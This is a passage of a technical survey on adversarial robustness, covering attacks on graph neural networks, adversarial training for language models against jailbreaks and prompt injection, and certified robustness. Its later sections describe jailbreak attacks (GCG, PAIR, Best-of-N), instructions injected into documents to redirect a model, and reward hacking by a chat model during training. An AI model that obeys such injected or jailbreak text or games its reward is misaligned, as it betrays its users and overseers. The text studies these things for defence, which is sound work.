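| Attention that distinguishes neighbours from other nodes (SAN, Polynormer) | A pair is either joined or not | The edge's weight multiplies the attention, which the model then rescales to sum to 1 |
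| Random-walk probabilities (GRIT) | None | The original formula |

The Laplacian is a matrix built from the edges and degrees, and its eigenvectors serve as coordinates for the nodes.

The requirements don't guarantee a useful gradient everywhere. Suppose two nodes are four steps apart. A new edge between them with weight 0.4 has length 2.5 and shortens the path. With weight 0.2, its length is 5, so the old path remains the shortest. The shortest-path encoding therefore gives no gradient for this edge until its weight passes 0.25. Below that weight, the gradient has to come from other components, such as the degrees.

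Foth and colleagues ran PR-BCD through these relaxed models. One of their tests used CLUSTER, a set of artificial graphs with six groups of nodes and one labelled node in each group. By flipping 1% of the edges, PR-BCD cut GRIT's accuracy from 79.0% to 44.1%, while a random search cut it only to 69.1%. Most of the flips involved the labelled nodes, which carry the only direct evidence about the groups. When the attack could not change these nodes' edges, accuracy fell only to 65.3%.

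In a more realistic test, the model had to decide whether a news story was fake from the network of Twitter users who had shared it. The attacker could add real users from other stories, but couldn't change the original network or invent a user's features. Added users also have fractional weights during the search. If a user has links of weight 0.2 and 0.5 to people in the network, the attack treats the user as present with probability $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, and scales the attention to that user accordingly. The table gives percentage accuracy on 50 stories per dataset, with a budget of 10% of the edges.

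| Model | Politics: no attack | Politics: random | Politics: gradient | Celebrities: no attack | Celebrities: random | Celebrities: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 92.0 | 85.0 | 67.0 | 98.0 | 61.5 | 38.0 |
| GRIT | 98.0 | 76.0 | 34.5 | 84.0 | 82.0 | 75.0 |
| SAN | 86.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 | 98.0 | 87.5 | 91.5 |

The most fragile model differs between the two datasets, so these results don't give a general ranking. An ordinary GCN was more robust than some of the transformers on this task, but on CLUSTER the transformers were more robust at small budgets.

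SAN seems to resist the attack on both datasets, which Foth and colleagues found surprising. But on celebrity stories, random search did more damage than the gradient attack, a common sign of poor gradients. On a third dataset, of Reddit discussions, flips computed for a GCN also hurt SAN more than the attack designed for SAN. SAN's apparent robustness may therefore be partly due to poor gradients from its relaxation.

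The more elaborate relaxations weren't always necessary. On political stories, using only the probability that each added user is present brought GRIT down to 34.5%. Without these probabilities, the gradients through the position encodings and degrees brought it down only to 54.5%. In some tests, one relaxation alone worked better than several together.

Adversarial training with these attacks made Graphormer much more robust. A GCN trained the same way gained little and ended up clearly less robust. Foth and colleagues attribute the difference to attention, which lets a transformer learn to disregard suspicious nodes, while a GCN weights messages by a fixed rule. Xu and colleagues' GCN did benefit from adversarial training, but it was tested on the graph it had trained on, whereas the fake-news models had to classify new graphs. Training a transformer this way is slow because the position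 encodings have to be recomputed for every altered graph.

### Greedy edge choice

Nettack, the attack of Zügner and colleagues, uses no relaxation. It replaces the GCN with a simpler model that has no non-linear steps between its two layers:

$$Z = \hat{A}^2 X W$$

$\hat{A}$ is the adjacency matrix scaled by the degrees, $X$ holds the features, and $W$ holds the learned weights. This model is simple enough that Nettack can directly calculate how each possible edit would change the target node's scores. Nettack makes the best edit, recalculates, and repeats until its budget runs out. It also rejects edits that would noticeably change the degree distribution or combine features that don't normally occur together (see the survey *Deep Learning on Graphs*, 2018), while PGD limits only the number of edge changes.

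The simplified model loses some accuracy. In tests on single nodes of Cora, PR-BCD was slightly stronger than Nettack for every network and budget that Geisler and colleagues tried. Its lead was larger over SGA, which also picks edges with a simplified linear network. On the graph of 169,000 papers, with a budget of a quarter of each target node's edges, PR-BCD fooled a GCN on 92% of the target nodes, while SGA fooled it on 58%. Nettack is still a strong baseline and did well in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026).

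Greedy search can also attack all the nodes at once. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Efficient and General Framework of Robust Training*, flipped a batch of the highest-scoring node pairs after each gradient computation. The greedy attack gave an error rate of 25.8% on Cora, compared with 28.0% for PGD, and could run on PubMed, where PGD couldn't. Flipping random batches and keeping those that raised the loss gave 24.9% on Cora, so most of the damage on this small graph didn't require gradients.

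### Meta-gradients for poisoning

The attacks so far change the graph after training. If the network trains on the altered graph, each edge affects the prediction both directly and through the learned weights. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) accounts for both effects by treating the graph as a setting of the training procedure. Training updates the weights $T$ times:

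$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(f_{\theta_t}(A))$$

The attacker then computes the gradient of the attack loss at $\theta_T$ with respect to $A$. Because every $\theta_t$ depends on $A$, backpropagation must run through all $T$ updates. This meta-gradient estimates how a small change to each edge would affect the network after training. The attack flips the edge with the highest score, retrains the network, and repeats.

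Xu and colleagues compared one version of this attack, Meta-Self, with a relaxed attack that alternates between training the network and taking PGD steps on the edges. The error rates are again for a budget of 5%.

| Attack | Cora: fixed network | Cora: retrained | Citeseer: fixed network | Citeseer: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Self | 22.7 | 29.6 | 31.2 | 39.7 |
| Alternating PGD, cross-entropy | 26.4 | 30.8 | 34.1 | 37.5 |
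| Alternating PGD, margin loss | 26.0 | 30.5 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

Neither approach was clearly better against retrained networks. Meta-Self did worse on the fixed network, as expected, because it was designed for retraining. Xu and colleagues caution that the retrained weights may themselves have been poor, which would make all the attacks on them look stronger.

Computing a meta-gradient for every flip takes a lot of time and memory. Liu and colleagues' attack relaxes all the edges at once and replaces full retraining with one training step from an already trained network. It did nearly as much damage as the best earlier attacks, using about a sixth of the time and about an eleventh of the memory. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) describes how PR-BCD can make poisoning attacks practical on larger graphs.

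### The smallest number of edges

A fixed budget is too small for some nodes and larger than necessary for others. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) presents MiBTack, an attack that looks for the fewest flips that change a particular node's label. It takes a PGD step within the current budget, turns every positive value into a real flip, and tests the result. If the label changes, MiBTack lowers the budget by at least one flip. Otherwise, it raises the budget.

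The projection limits the number of positive entries, whereas that of Xu and colleagues limits their sum, so rounding can never exceed the budget. With a budget of $\Delta$ flips, it subtracts the $(\Delta+1)$-th largest entry from all of them and clips the result. For $(0.9, 0.7, 0.3)$ and a budget of 1, it subtracts 0.7 and leaves $(0.2, 0, 0)$.

Zhang and colleagues attacked 250 nodes in each of four graphs and compared MiBTack with a version that chooses its flips greedily. Both fooled a GCN on every node. The table gives the total number of flips.

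| Graph | Greedy | MiBTack | MiBTack, flips per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 385 | 330 | 1.3 |
| Citeseer | 484 | 444 | 1.8 |
| Polblogs | 2,038 | 1,961 | 7.8 |
| PubMed | 357 | 348 | 1.4 |

MiBTack reduced the number of flips by 14% on Cora but only about 3% on PubMed. When one or two flips are enough, a greedy search has few combinations to miss. Polblogs, a network of political blogs, needs more flips because its nodes have many more links.

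The number of flips also measures each node's robustness. Nodes with more neighbours were generally harder to attack, but many needed fewer flips than half their neighbour count. The GCN was overconfident on the nodes easiest to attack and underconfident on the hardest.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a defence that removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. On Cora, it restored accuracy on the attacked nodes from zero to about 70%. When they limited the attack to edges that the defence would keep, accuracy fell back to near zero, though the attack needed a few more edge flips.

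### Perturbing features and hidden layers

Another way to use gradients on a graph is to leave the edges alone and perturb the nodes' feature vectors, as Miyato and colleagues did with word embeddings. *Robust Optimization as Data Augmentation for Large-scale Graphs* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduces FLAG, a training method that adds a perturbation to every node's features and takes three gradient steps to increase the loss. The backward pass in each step also gives a gradient for the network's weights, and FLAG adds these up for a single update. It doesn't project the perturbation, because there is no accepted limit on how far a node's features can move before the change becomes noticeable. When the features are discrete, as in molecules, FLAG perturbs the first continuous layer instead.

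The aim is better accuracy on unaltered graphs. The table shows some of the results, on each benchmark's own measure, where higher is better.

| Task | Model | Ordinary training | FLAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product categories | GAT, a network with attention | 79.45 | 81.76 |
| Product categories | Network that ignores edges | 61.06 | 62.41 |
| Drug interactions | GCN | 37.07 | 51.41 |
| Protein functions | GraphSAGE | 77.68 | 76.57 |

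FLAG usually helped, though not on the protein data with this model. It also helped the network that ignores edges, which suggests that part of the benefit doesn't depend on the graph. Kong and colleagues suspect that FLAG helps because the features are discrete, since adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. To test this, they added random noise to Cora's zero-one features to make them continuous. Training on perturbed features helped when there was no added noise and began to hurt as the noise increased.

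Latent adversarial training perturbs a GCN's first hidden layer, and *Unifying Adversarial Perturbation for Graph Neural Networks* (2025) perturbs all the hidden layers. In *Graph Adversarial Training*, Feng, He and colleagues (2019) also accounted for the influence of neighbouring nodes when perturbing the features, and reported accuracy 4.51% higher than with ordinary training.

Better accuracy on unaltered graphs does not show that a model is robust to edge changes. *GraphDefense* (Wang, Liu and Hsieh, 2019) shows that training on perturbed features is equivalent to training on perturbed edges, but only when the perturbation is small. Suppose a node averages the vectors of three neighbours, all equal to $(1, 0)$, and the attacker links it to a node with the vector $(0, 1)$. If the new edge has a weight of 0.01, the average moves by only 0.005, and tiny changes to the neighbours' features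 can produce the same effect. A real edge has a weight of 1 and moves the average by 0.35, to $(0.75, 0.25)$. Matching that without a new edge would require moving all three neighbours' vectors by 0.35.

A larger perturbation budget could cover such a shift, but it would also cover shifts in directions that no available node could cause, just as a ball around a word embedding includes vectors that don't correspond to any synonym. Edges also determine which nodes' features can affect the target. In a network with two rounds of message passing, changing the features of a node five steps away has no effect on the target, but adding a single edge can make that node a direct neighbour.

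## Adversarial training with continuous perturbations

Adversarial training runs an attack at every training step, so the attack has to be fast. For text, a gradient step on the embeddings is much faster than a search over words, but an attacker at test time can only submit words. Training on embeddings is therefore a useful defence only if it also protects against changes not included in training. Earlier results are mixed. Training on ASCC's averages of synonym embeddings protected against real substitutions about as well as training on PCAA's real texts, whereas training on PGD's feature vectors barely helped URET's domain-name classifier.

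### The cost of the inner loop

In adversarial training, an inner loop attacks the training inputs and an outer loop updates the model. Earlier attacks gradually become less useful as the model changes, so the inner loop has to run again.

Ten PGD steps on embeddings take ten forward and backward passes. A text attack takes many more because it must test candidates on the model. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, ran searches of up to 512 steps with 256 candidates per step, or up to 131,072 candidates for one text. Attacking a three-billion-parameter model with HotFlip on 300 texts took about 24 hours on one GPU.

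Much faster attacks exist, but they are still slow for training. According to *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the fastest gradient-based text attacks take about one GPU-minute per example. At that rate, attacking each of the paper's 19,157 training examples once would take about 320 GPU-hours. By contrast, in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) completed whole training runs on embeddings in 13 to 17 minutes, using different data and models with seven or eight billion parameters.

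### From text classifiers to chat models

FreeLB (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) applied multi-step embedding perturbations to large pre-trained text models such as BERT. Like FLAG on graphs, it adds up the weight gradients from all the perturbation steps and uses the sum to update the weights. Its main purpose was to improve accuracy on ordinary text, as in the earlier work of Miyato and colleagues.

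Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used embedding perturbations to defend chat models against jailbreaks, prompts that make a model answer requests it should refuse. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), uses harmful requests $x$, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The inner loop looks for a perturbation $\delta^*$ that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible, while moving each token's embedding by at most $\epsilon$. In Fu and Wang's notation, slightly simplified, the outer loop then solves

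$$\min_\theta \; -\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(r \mid e(x)+\delta^*)}{p_\theta(h \mid e(x)+\delta^*)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $e(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings. The first term makes the refusal more likely than the harmful answer. The second trains the model on ordinary questions and answers, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

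The perturbed prompt doesn't have to keep its meaning, because the model should avoid the harmful answer whatever the prompt is. This removes a common difficulty with text, where an edit may change the correct label.

Fu and Wang trained six models this way and tested them on 100 harmful requests. The table gives percentages before and after training for two of their six attacks. GCG uses gradient scores like HotFlip's to find a string of tokens to add to the request, and PAIR has another language model rewrite the request. The win rate is the share of ordinary answers that a judge model preferred to an older model's, corrected for length.

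| Model | GCG: before | GCG: after | PAIR: before | PAIR: after | Win rate: before | Win rate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 64.4 | 7.8 | 76.9 | 36.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 91.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 24.2 | 13.4 | 86.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 41.8 | 5.0 | 86.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 46.2 | 15.2 | 91.1 | 77.1 |
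| Gemma 2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 21.0 | 4.4 | 64.0 | 41.8 |

Training on perturbed embeddings clearly also protected the models against attacks in real text, including PAIR's rewritten requests, which don't resemble small perturbations. But every model also gave worse answers to ordinary requests. Mistral's win rate fell so far that part of its robustness may come from a general loss of ability, since a model that answers everything badly also gives fewer useful answers to harmful requests.

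### A theory of the embedding radius

Fu and Wang also tried to explain why training on perturbed embeddings protects against changes to the input. They studied a linear transformer with one attention layer and no softmax. Its prompt consists of $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem, each a vector $x_i$ with its answer $y_i$, followed by a new vector whose answer the model must predict. An embedding matrix $W$ turns each $x_i$ into $Wx_i$. During training, an adversary moves each of these embeddings by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, an attacker instead moves the last $M$ input vectors by up to $\rho$.

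For the trained model, they proved that the expected error under attack is at most

$$\mathcal{O}\left(\frac{(1 + M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4 + \epsilon^4}\right) + \mathcal{O}(1)$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much $W$ stretches its input in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. A larger training radius $\epsilon$ lowers the first term. For example, if the only singular value is 1, the ratio $\sigma^4/(\sigma^4+\epsilon^4)$ falls from 1 at $\epsilon = 0$ to 0.5 at $\epsilon = 1$ and 0.06 at $\epsilon = 2$.

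This result falls short of explaining jailbreaks. The inputs are random vectors that can change continuously, so the theorem doesn't cover replacing one token with another. The proof also analyses the minimiser of an upper bound on the training loss, not of the loss itself.

The singular values also pose a difficulty because they come from the trained matrix and may depend on $\epsilon$. If the singular value in the example doubled as the radius went from 1 to 2, the ratio would stay at 0.5. Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings to prevent a model from offsetting a fixed perturbation budget in this way.

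The second term of the bound doesn't shrink as $\epsilon$ grows. In Fu and Wang's formula for the trained model's prediction, a very large radius pushes every prediction towards zero if $W$ stays the same. Such a model is hard to attack because its predictions barely depend on the prompt, including the solved examples. The theory therefore allows for the kind of quality loss seen in the chat models.

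The bound also suggests that the singular values should be neither very large nor very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on their variance. With the penalty, Vicuna's win rate after training was 65.1%, up from 36.7% without it, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama 3.1, the win rate fell from 45.7% to 29.7%. These comparisons don't isolate the penalty's effect, because the new version also reduced the adversarial loss weight from 0.5 to 0.1. The main experiments all used a radius of 0.05, so they don't test whether a larger radius helps.

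### Prompts far from the training data

Embedding perturbations stay close to each training prompt, but a rewording of the same request may be far from it in embedding space. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, point out that a model may refuse an optimised attack string and still answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. They distinguish two sources of error: the inner loop may fail to find the worst perturbation of a prompt, and the training set may leave out whole kinds of prompt.

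*MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) widens the coverage by combining text attacks, such as paraphrases, with embedding perturbations. Distributional adversarial training (DAT), by Hu and colleagues, gets its prompts from a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given harmful answer. For each answer, they generated 1,000 prompts, kept the 16 that worked best on the target model, and ran CAT on those.

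The table gives percentages for Llama 3 8B. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a prompt, and inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. "Any attack" counts a request if at least one attack succeeded, and simply repeating the original request counts as an attack. The last column shows how often the model answers harmless requests.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests |
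|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

Embedding perturbations and new prompts protect against different attacks. Adding perturbations to the diffusion prompts cut the success rate of Best-of-N from 88% to zero, and adding the prompts to CAT cut the success rate of inpainting from 88% to 32%. On Qwen2.5 14B, at least one attack succeeded on 93% of requests after training with CAT, 75% with MixAT and 18% with DAT.

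DAT's lead comes almost entirely from inpainting attacks. Its training prompts were made in the same way, although for requests from a different benchmark. Against the other attacks, it did about as well as CAT and MixAT. The effectiveness of the training prompts mattered, not just their number. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts per answer instead of the 16 most effective, the model resisted 39% of inpainting attacks instead of 78%, while complying with harmless requests at the same rate.

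Another way to improve CAT is to change how much each example counts. WARDEN, from *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* by Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), replaces the average adversarial loss with a worst case over nearby weightings of the examples. Example $i$, with loss $L_i$, then gets the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(L_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(L_j/\tau)}$$

For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, $\tau = 10$ gives weights of 0.45 and 0.55, while $\tau = 1$ gives 0.12 and 0.88. WARDEN adjusts $\tau$ during training and leaves the inner loop unchanged.

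The gains were largest where the original method was weak. For CAPO, a version of CAT that learns from preferences, WARDEN cut the average success rate of four attacks on Mistral 7B from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Zephyr 7B, it cut the rate from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless queries that the model answered properly fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. For MixAT, which was already strong, the average attack success rate on Llama 3 fell from 3.1% to 1.3%.

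The test used only 40 harmful requests, so small differences mean little. Results also varied a great deal between training runs. GCG succeeded on 2.5% of requests against the released CAT version of Llama 3 and on 22.5% against a version that Zhang and colleagues retrained with the public code.

### Edited and inserted text

Jailbreak tests rely on a judge to decide whether an answer is harmful. Tamber and colleagues avoided needing a judge by studying models that score texts, where an attack succeeds if a bad text outscores a good one. They tested reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training, and two kinds of search model.

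Their PGD training took a single gradient step from a random point in an $\ell_2$ ball around the embeddings. For training on text, they also used only one step, such as one HotFlip replacement per text, and penalised the model if the edited text scored higher than the original. Using one step limits the compute needed for discrete training, but it makes the attack in the inner loop weak.

The table gives attack success rates, in percent, for reward models based on Llama 3.2 3B. Simple edits include swapped characters and deleted words. The masked-model attack replaces words with suggestions from a language model. In the last column, the attacker inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises. Combined training uses PGD, simple edits, HotFlip and inserted text.

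| Training | Simple edits | HotFlip | Masked model | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| PGD | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Simple edits | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| HotFlip | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Inserted text | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

PGD training cut HotFlip's success rate by less than three percentage points, while HotFlip training cut it by 27. HotFlip training also helped much more against simple edits, so its advantage isn't limited to the attack used in training. PGD training raised the average number of edits HotFlip needed from 94 to 123, and HotFlip training raised it to 258. These averages count each failed attack as 512 edits.

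The gap was much smaller for dense retrievers, one of the two kinds of search model. HotFlip always succeeded against them, taking an average of 17 edits against PGD-trained retrievers and 18 against HotFlip-trained ones. PGD training also gave retrievers the best search results on unaltered text, which is consistent with other work where embedding perturbations improved accuracy.

Neither PGD nor HotFlip training reliably helped against inserted text. Against rerankers, which read the query and passage together, inserted sentences raised the score in 21.1% of cases after ordinary training, 20.1% after PGD, 21.8% after HotFlip and 0.2% after training on inserted text. This is likely because PGD and HotFlip training barely change the length of the text, so the model never learns to discount an added sentence. Combined training gave the best protection overall, although HotFlip training alone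 protected rerankers better against HotFlip.

These results are evidence against one-step PGD, but a stronger inner loop might do better. Tamber and colleagues also chose the medium perturbation radius in these tests for its low loss on unaltered text, not for robustness.

They then trained ordinary and combined reward models based on the larger Llama 3.1 8B, and used them to train a chat model of the same size. In this setting the chat model acts as the attacker, because training rewards any answer that scores highly, even if the score is a mistake, a problem called reward hacking. A judge model compared the resulting chat models on 1,774 prompts. With the weaker of two penalties for moving away from the original chat model, it rated the one trained with the combined reward model better in 46.3% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model better in 42.6%. With the stronger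 penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%.

Both differences were statistically significant, and the chat models trained with the robust reward model stayed closer to the original. These results are consistent with less reward hacking, but Tamber and colleagues didn't count hacked answers directly. The experiment used all four training methods together, so it doesn't show whether the embedding perturbations contributed.

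### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a language model reads while working for somebody else. A common defence is to train the model, usually with the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, to prefer an answer to the user's request over one that follows the injected instruction.

Chen and colleagues added continuous perturbations to DPO training on Llama 3.1 8B. They put ten adjustable embeddings into or after the injected text and optimised them for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injection. The three placements and two step counts gave six versions. They tested these and ordinary DPO training on fixed injections against the same six fixed attack templates. MMLU-Pro is a test of general knowledge, and the figures are percentages.

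| Training | Steps | Attack success | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.1 | 46.5 |
| Fixed text | – | 1.8 | 46.7 |
| Embeddings at random places | 5 | 7.0 | 45.3 |
| | 10 | 4.4 | 40.4 |
| Embeddings between sentences | 5 | 3.3 | 45.2 |
| | 10 | 2.2 | 25.9 |
| Embeddings at the end | 5 | 4.4 | 46.7 |
| | 10 | 2.2 | 38.9 |

None of the continuous versions was as robust as the one trained on fixed text, and longer inner loops lowered general ability. However, the fixed templates are a poor test of the difference, because the model trained on fixed text had seen similar injections and adaptive searches against it still succeeded 85–95% of the time. Chen and colleagues didn't report how the continuous versions did against such searches.

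They instead put a text search into the inner loop. One language model proposed injections, another judged the results, and after 240 attempts the training used the best injection. Training took 18 hours on 16 GPUs. They also changed the loss, because DPO compares the new model with the undefended model on the injected input, where the undefended model tends to obey the injection. The new SecPO loss gives the undefended model the clean input:

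$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x_{\text{clean}})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x_{\text{clean}})}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the undefended model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ is a constant. The response $y_w$ answers the user, and the response $y_l$ follows the injection. Compared with DPO, this loss gives larger updates on examples where the injection strongly sways the undefended model.

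The table gives success rates, in percent, for three attacks that the training didn't use. The genetic search and TAP could try 800 injections per example, while PISmith, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, could try ten.

| Training | Genetic search | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text, DPO | 89.1 | 84.6 | 95.1 |
| Searched text, DPO | 29.2 | 31.9 | 23.5 |
| Searched text, SecPO | 12.3 | 12.2 | 7.0 |

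Average performance on six ordinary benchmarks barely changed. Chen and colleagues also reused the injections found for this model to train Qwen3.6 27B with the SecPO loss. The genetic search's success rate fell to 13.3%, compared with 93.7% after DPO training on fixed text. A defender can therefore run the compute-intensive search once and train several models on the results, which weakens the argument that continuous perturbations save compute.

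The larger model also resisted injections written on images, although it was trained only on text. The attack success rate was zero for all three of the attacker's goals, compared with 77–100% for the undefended model and the one trained on fixed text. The injections were readable instructions, so this result doesn't show that the model resists small changes to pixels.

### Edge changes in graphs

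For graphs, training on perturbed node features, as FLAG does, takes little compute but covers only edge changes with small effects. Training on edge changes is a more direct defence, but early studies disagreed about how well it works.

In *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) traced part of the problem to the evaluations. Earlier studies usually trained and tested on the same graph, so the model had already seen the test nodes and their original edges. A defender could achieve perfect robustness to evasion attacks by storing that graph and ignoring any later changes to it, without teaching the network anything that helps on a new node. Xu and colleagues' experiments on Cora and Citeseer have this weakness.

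Gosch and colleagues therefore tested on nodes that were absent during training. In this setting, adversarial training was one of the strongest defences against edge changes, especially for networks that learn how much weight to give near and distant neighbours. This agrees with the fake-news experiments of Foth and colleagues, where adversarial training helped a transformer much more than a GCN. Gosch and colleagues also extended PR-BCD to limit the changes at each node as well as in the whole graph, so that an attack can't replace nearly all of one node's links.

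### Models with several types of input

A model that combines text, sound and video needs a training method that suits all three. One option is to perturb the features the model computes from each type of input, which are continuous even for text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, which introduces the VARMAT method.

VARMAT sets the budget for input type $m$ to $\lambda \lVert x_m \rVert$, a fixed share of the length of its feature vector $x_m$. To first order, a gradient step of that size raises the loss by $\lambda \lVert x_m \rVert \lVert g_m \rVert$, where $g_m$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to those features. If the video features have length 10 and gradient length 0.3, and the text features have length 5 and gradient length 0.2, the same $\lambda$ raises the loss three times as much through the video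 as through the text. VARMAT adds a penalty on the gradient lengths to ordinary adversarial training, so training focuses most on the input types with the steepest gradients.

Adding VARMAT with $\lambda = 0.5$ to a fast one-step training method raised accuracy under PGD from 55.8% to 68.5% on a sentiment task with video, text and sound. On a digit task with images and sound, the best accuracy under PGD was only 11.1%, up from 0.4%, and accuracy without an attack fell from 67.7% to 62.2%.

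These attacks change features, and the resulting features may not correspond to any real input. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues also attacked the inputs themselves, testing VARMAT against a variant that added a penalty on the length of the features. Shrinking the features shrinks the attacker's budget, so this variant can look robust without being so. Under feature-space attacks, it was more accurate than VARMAT with all four training methods they tried (72.8–75.8% against 65.6–68.6%). When PGD changed the inputs instead, with $\lambda = 0.1$, it was less accurate with all four (2.8–29.5% against 9.6–53.7%). The input attack could exceed the valid range of the data, and the comparison didn't include training without either penalty, so it doesn't show whether VARMAT's gains over ordinary adversarial training extend to real inputs.

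## Certificates for continuous and discrete inputs

Researchers usually test a defence by attacking it, but an attack can fail even when another would succeed. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) measured how much such tests can overstate robustness. The attacker could make up to three typos in a sentence from a film review, each replacing a character with one next to it on the keyboard. The sentences were short enough to test every combination of typos, up to 1.4 million for a single sentence. The table gives percentage accuracy.

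| Training | No attack | HotFlip | Every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| HotFlip typos | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Interval bounds | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

Training on HotFlip's typos seemed to work very well against HotFlip, but about two thirds of the sentences that survived HotFlip had another combination of typos that changed the label. In one example, changing "seen" to "sern" was enough, but HotFlip did not find that change. The gap was much smaller for synonym substitutions, where a sentence had at most 5,136 permitted versions.

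### Larger sets as safe bounds

Testing every combination is impossible for longer texts. A certificate instead covers a continuous set $\bar S(x)$ that contains the whole perturbation set, and computes an upper bound $U(x)$ on the loss there:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'), y) \;\le\; \max_{z \in \bar S(x)} L(f(z), y) \;\le\; U(x)$$

A defender can safely include the extra points in $\bar S(x)$, even though they can mislead an attacker. If no point in the larger set changes the prediction, no real input in it does either.

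A relaxation can fail to certify a sentence that is in fact robust, either because it includes a vector that corresponds to no text or because the bound $U(x)$ is loose. The share of inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certificate is therefore a lower bound on its robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes the lowest and highest value that each unit of a network can take. If a unit has weights $a$ and bias $b$, and its inputs lie between $l$ and $u$, its value before the activation function lies in the interval

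$$a \cdot \frac{l+u}{2} + b \;\pm\; |a| \cdot \frac{u-l}{2}$$

where $|a|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the interval with 0.

With the same embeddings as before, the smallest box around "good" and its synonyms "fine", "decent" and "great" runs from 0.2 to 1.3 in the first coordinate and from 0.4 to 0.6 in the second. Suppose a layer has two units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_1 - e_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_1 + 2e_2)$, and the model calls a review positive if $h_2 - h_1$ is above 0. For $h_1$, the centre is $0.75 - 0.5 = 0.25$ and the half-width is $0.55 + 0.1 = 0.65$, so the interval is $-0.4$ to 0.9 before the ReLU and 0 to 0.9 after it.

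| Word | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| fine | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| decent | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| great | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| IBP bounds | 0 to 0.9 | 1.0 to 2.5 | 0.1 to 2.5 |

The score is at least 0.1, so no synonym can change the label. The bound is loose, though, because the real minimum is 1.0. IBP combines the lowest $h_2$, which comes from "decent", with the highest $h_1$, which comes from "great", and no word produces both. If the model required a score above 0.5, all four words would still pass, but IBP couldn't prove it.

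### Certified synonym substitution

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, put such a box around each word's synonyms in a film review. The median review had $10^{31}$ permitted versions. They also trained networks to minimise a mixture of the ordinary loss and the IBP bound. Backpropagation can compute gradients of this mixture because the bound is a formula in the weights. The table gives percentage accuracy on 1,000 reviews.

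| Training | CNN: certified | CNN: genetic attack | LSTM: certified | LSTM: genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 6.9 |
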